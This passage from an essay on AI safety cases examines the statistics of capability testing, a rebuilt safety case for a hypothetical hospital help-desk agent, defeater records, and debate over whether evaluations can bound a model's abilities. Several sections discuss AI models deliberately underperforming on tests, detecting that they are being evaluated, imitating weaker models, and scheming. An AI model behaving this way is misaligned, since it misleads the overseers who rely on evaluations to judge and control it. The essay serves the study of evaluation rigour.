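Suppose the developer adds two more break-in tests, each with a 30% miss rate. If the tests' misses are independent, an agent with the ability fails all three tests only 2.7% of the time. After three failures, the probability that the agent has the ability falls to about 0.7%.

Now suppose all three tests use the same scaffold, with a 25% chance that some fault in it stops an able agent from succeeding at anything. When the scaffold works, each test misses an able agent about 7% of the time. Each test's overall miss rate is still 30%, but an able agent now fails all three about 25% of the time. Three failures leave the probability that the agent is able at 6.2%, barely below the 7.1% after one.

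Barrett and colleagues give a general formula for this. Let *C* be the claim that the agent lacks the ability, and let *E*₁ and *E*₂ be its failures on two tests. The second failure multiplies confidence in *C* by

P(*E*₂ | *C* and *E*₁) / P(*E*₂ | *E*₁)

With the shared scaffold, this ratio is about 1.01, because the first failure already makes the second likely. With independent tests it is about 1.05, which raises confidence from 93% to 98%. The developer would therefore gain more from a second team with its own scaffold than from further tests by the first team.

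*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) describes a more extreme kind of dependence. If a model detects that it is being tested and adopts one strategy throughout, thousands of answers may reveal only that single choice.

### Counting failures

If the agent succeeds at each attempt with probability *p*, it fails all of 300 independent attempts with probability (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. At *p* = 1% this is about 5%, so 300 failures in 300 attempts give a 95% upper confidence bound of about 1% on *p*. Drug researchers use a shortcut called the rule of three, which puts the bound at 3/*n* after *n* patients without a given side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* dates the rule's first discussion in the medical literature to 1975.

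The true rate could be zero, but the 300 failures don't exclude a rate near 1%. At that rate, an attacker who made 1,000 independent attempts would almost certainly succeed at least once (99.996%). To show with 95% confidence that an attacker has at most a 5% chance of any success in 1,000 attempts, the developer would need about 58,000 attempts without a success.

Kaur calculates how much a clean result should change someone's mind. If 520 test prompts produce no harmful output, the odds that the model's harm rate is 1% rather than 0.5% fall about 14-fold, while the odds that it is 0.1% rather than 0.05% fall only about 1.3-fold. Tests of this size therefore provide a good deal of evidence about common harms but very little about rare ones.

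A test that better separates dangerous models from acceptable ones helps more than a longer test. In one of Kaur's hypothetical examples, a red-team campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the campaign fails, the odds that the model is dangerous fall ninefold. It would take about 4,400 clean prompts to lower the odds as much when the choice is between the 0.1% and 0.05% rates. A campaign that succeeded equally often against both kinds of model would provide no evidence, however high its success rate.

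The bound also covers only tasks like those the testers sampled. Three hundred failures against one practice server are weak evidence about servers with different software. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for a side effect, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) extrapolates from small tests to the scale of deployment, assuming that the test queries resemble later ones. That assumption is often reasonable for ordinary users, but an attacker will look for inputs that the testers never tried.

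### The hospital safety case, rebuilt

The original claim, that the agent cannot attack computer networks, is very broad. Barrett and colleagues point out that a developer can choose between a strong claim and a weaker one held with more confidence. The hospital's developer could instead claim that nobody with a cybersecurity apprentice's skill and $10,000 to spend could use the agent, through the ticket queue, to take over one of the group's servers during the contract.

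"It was not trained on this" would no longer carry the argument. The developer would offer six other things:

| Item | At the hospital | Premise it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Direct tests in the target domain | Break-ins on varied practice servers modelled on the hospital's own, by the agent alone and with a person directing it | 3: the agent fails because it lacks the ability |
| Fine-tuning up to a stated budget | Training on up to 1,000 worked break-ins with $10,000 of computing, followed by the same tests | 3, and 5 where an update involves further training |
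| Measured cost of acquiring the ability | The examples, computing and expert time it takes before a copy first succeeds | 5: the claim holds throughout the contract |
| Margin below the danger level | Failure on easier break-ins as well as on the full attack | 3 and 5 |
| Limits on tools and permissions | Access only to help-desk servers, and a phone call to staff before any password reset | 4: no serious route to the harm avoids the missing ability |
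| Conditions that void the case | A new base model, new tools, wider permissions, stolen weights, or a successful break-in by anyone using the same model | 5 |

The training records and transfer measurements, which supported premises 1 and 2, now only help set the prior and decide what to test.

Fine-tuning on human demonstrations may not bring out the agent's best performance. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* gives an example from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, where AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts did. An agent trained to copy people might do worse than one left to find its own methods. The developer should therefore try reinforcement learning too, although Clymer and colleagues warn that a failure of reinforcement learning is weaker evidence, because the method does not directly encourage a model to explore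 intelligently.

The developer needs to continue testing past the fine-tuning budget to find how many examples it takes for a copy to succeed. If a copy fails after 1,000 examples but succeeds after 5,000, the hospital learns roughly how much more data an attacker would need. If the developer stops at 1,000, the hospital can't tell whether 1,100 would have been enough.

The margin must allow for improvements during the year. Suppose a full takeover has ten steps and the fine-tuned agent completes two. The developer could agree to withdraw the claim if any later version completes five. Barnett and Thiergart warn that a system that barely fails at each part of a dangerous task might learn what it lacks from information it finds while working. An agent that completes nine steps therefore leaves almost no margin, even though it fails the test.

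The limits on tools and permissions would stop the impostor who asks for a doctor's password, but they belong in a separate control argument.

The conditions that void the case are useful only if someone notices when they occur. The developer should require its supplier to notify it of any change to the base model, and could also run the same tests every week to look for unexplained changes.

### Recording the reasons for doubt

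Barrett and colleagues sort defeaters, stated reasons for doubting a safety case, into three kinds. A rebutting defeater is direct evidence against the claim, such as an outsider using the agent to break into a server. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the quality of the evidence, such as a scoring program that rejected successful break-ins. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim, such as a practice server that is nothing like the hospital's.

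Under this method, a claim counts as unsupported until the developer refutes each defeater or someone accepts that defeater as a remaining risk. Any claim that depends on an unsupported claim is also unsupported, up to the case's top-level claim.

In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) reviewed 46 papers and designed a standard record for documenting defeaters. The record covers who raised the doubt, what prompted it, which version and setting the doubt applies to, why it matters, how the developer responded and what risk remains. It also lists events that should reopen the question.

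For the hospital, one card might read "the base model learned to attack networks in pretraining". The developer would respond with the fine-tuning tests. The remaining risk would be an attacker with more than $10,000, and a new base model would reopen the question. Gohar and colleagues also recommend keeping rejected objections so that later reviewers can see why the developer dismissed them. They tried the cards on two systems but did not test whether the cards help reviewers find more mistakes.

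To counter developers' bias towards their own product, *Assurance 2.0* (2020) suggests building a countercase, a full argument for the opposite conclusion. At the hospital, a separate team would use any evidence it could find to argue that the agent can attack the network. In *Declare and Justify* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers state and justify the assumptions behind their tests, including that they have considered the relevant threats, chosen valid proxy tasks and adequately elicited the agent's abilities. They think developers cannot yet justify many of these assumptions well.

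Putting numbers on this is difficult. If the developer splits premise 3 into five independent claims and is 97% sure of each, multiplying them gives 86%, which may be lower than the developer's confidence in the undivided premise. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that a more thorough case can score worse for this reason. They also used GPT-4o-mini to simulate 50 experts estimating how likely various defeaters were to hold. The simulated panel estimated a 73% chance that attackers' own datasets would undermine the tests. Repeated runs gave similar answers, which shows that the method is consistent but not that the estimate is accurate.

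### Whether tests can set an upper bound

Barnett and Thiergart argue that tests can show that a model has at least a certain level of ability but can never establish a maximum. A tester has no principled way to know that elicitation was as good as possible, and a new scaffold or further training may turn failure into success. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) calls this a commonplace and adds that, under its assumptions, no amount of behavioural testing will expose a capable model that perfectly imitates a weaker one, however good the evaluator.

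Redwood Research, which studies how to use untrusted AI systems safely, starts from nearly the opposite position. It defines a capability evaluation as one that puts an upper bound on how badly particular models could score on some measure of risk in a particular deployment. The tester replaces the attacker with a red team that is at least as capable. For example, 100 full-time contractors may outnumber all the lone terrorists likely to try an attack, and may be more skilled. If the contractors fail, the terrorists probably would too.

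Much of this disagreement is about what the bound covers. Barnett and Thiergart reject a bound on everything a model could ever do, but accept that tests could in principle assess misuse if the testers outperform the attackers. Redwood Research restricts its bound to a fixed deployment and calls the effectiveness of elicitation "a messy empirical question". When tools and methods keep changing, it proposes repeating the tests periodically, but this protects people only while the model stays on secure servers.

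Researchers disagree about whether developers can rule out that a model is deliberately underperforming. Redwood Research thinks they sometimes could, for example by checking for abilities that fall suspiciously below the trend from earlier models. A model that hid only a few abilities would stand out, while one that hid many would be more likely to lose the habit during ordinary training. Barnett and Thiergart are less hopeful, because testers have no examples of attacks that nobody has thought of.

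*Development and interpretation of evals is complicated*, a LessWrong discussion, suggests that testers could give up on strict guarantees and instead forecast a range of likely abilities, then require the top of that range to stay below an agreed threshold. The hospital's developer could defend such a bound for someone who can only submit tickets, but not for an intruder with the weights, who can keep trying new methods for years after the developer's last test.

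*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) uses "upper bound" in a third sense, to mean the best result an agent can achieve under favourable conditions. Testers look for this result in a few long tasks, removing obstacles such as refusals and broken websites. A success found this way is a lower bound in Barnett and Thiergart's sense, because it shows that the agent can do at least that much.

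### Doubts about high-assurance cases

Ryan Greenblatt, who led the research on password-locked models, doubts that companies will produce convincing safety cases for the most dangerous systems, meaning AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all mental work. If companies build such AI within four years of his writing, he puts their chance of making a high-assurance safety case below 20%. That case would have to show, in a form others could audit, that a company's AI had less than about a 0.25% chance of causing an existential catastrophe over the company's lifetime.

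One obstacle is that the company would have to protect its model from the best state hackers. Another is that scheming is hard to rule out. Greenblatt thinks that even unusually favourable evidence might lower his estimate of scheming only to about 3%. The company would then need further evidence that is about 13 times as likely if the model is safe as if it is not. The hospital's calculation has the same difficulty on a smaller scale. To get from 1.3% to 0.25%, the developer would need another independent test with a miss rate below about 19%.

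He also expects competition to stop companies from pausing for the years this work might take. He thinks a company more responsible than its rivals often shouldn't pause, because it could use its own AI to reduce the danger from theirs. He would prioritize tests that could produce clear evidence of danger, and worries about researchers building tests whose bad results would change nobody's decision.

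Feakins and colleagues think Greenblatt's criticism applies to the way AI developers have used safety cases. Greenblatt wants developers to concentrate on gathering evidence, and a safety case in engineering is supposed to organise that evidence. Feakins and colleagues share the concern about "paper safety", in which a company writes a document to justify a decision it has already made. But better engineering practice doesn't address Greenblatt's point about competition, because a company can document a risk carefully and still decide to take it.

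The hospital has an easier problem, since its agent is far less capable and the hospital can decline to buy it. To reduce the danger of paper safety, the hospital could agree with the developer before testing starts on which results would stop the purchase. Feakins and colleagues also describe the British practice of reducing risk until further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit, after which a responsible person decides whether to accept the remaining risk. At the hospital, that person would need to know that 1.3% is the chance that the agent has the ability, not the chance of an attack, and that this figure depends on a 20% prior and a 5% miss rate that nobody has measured.
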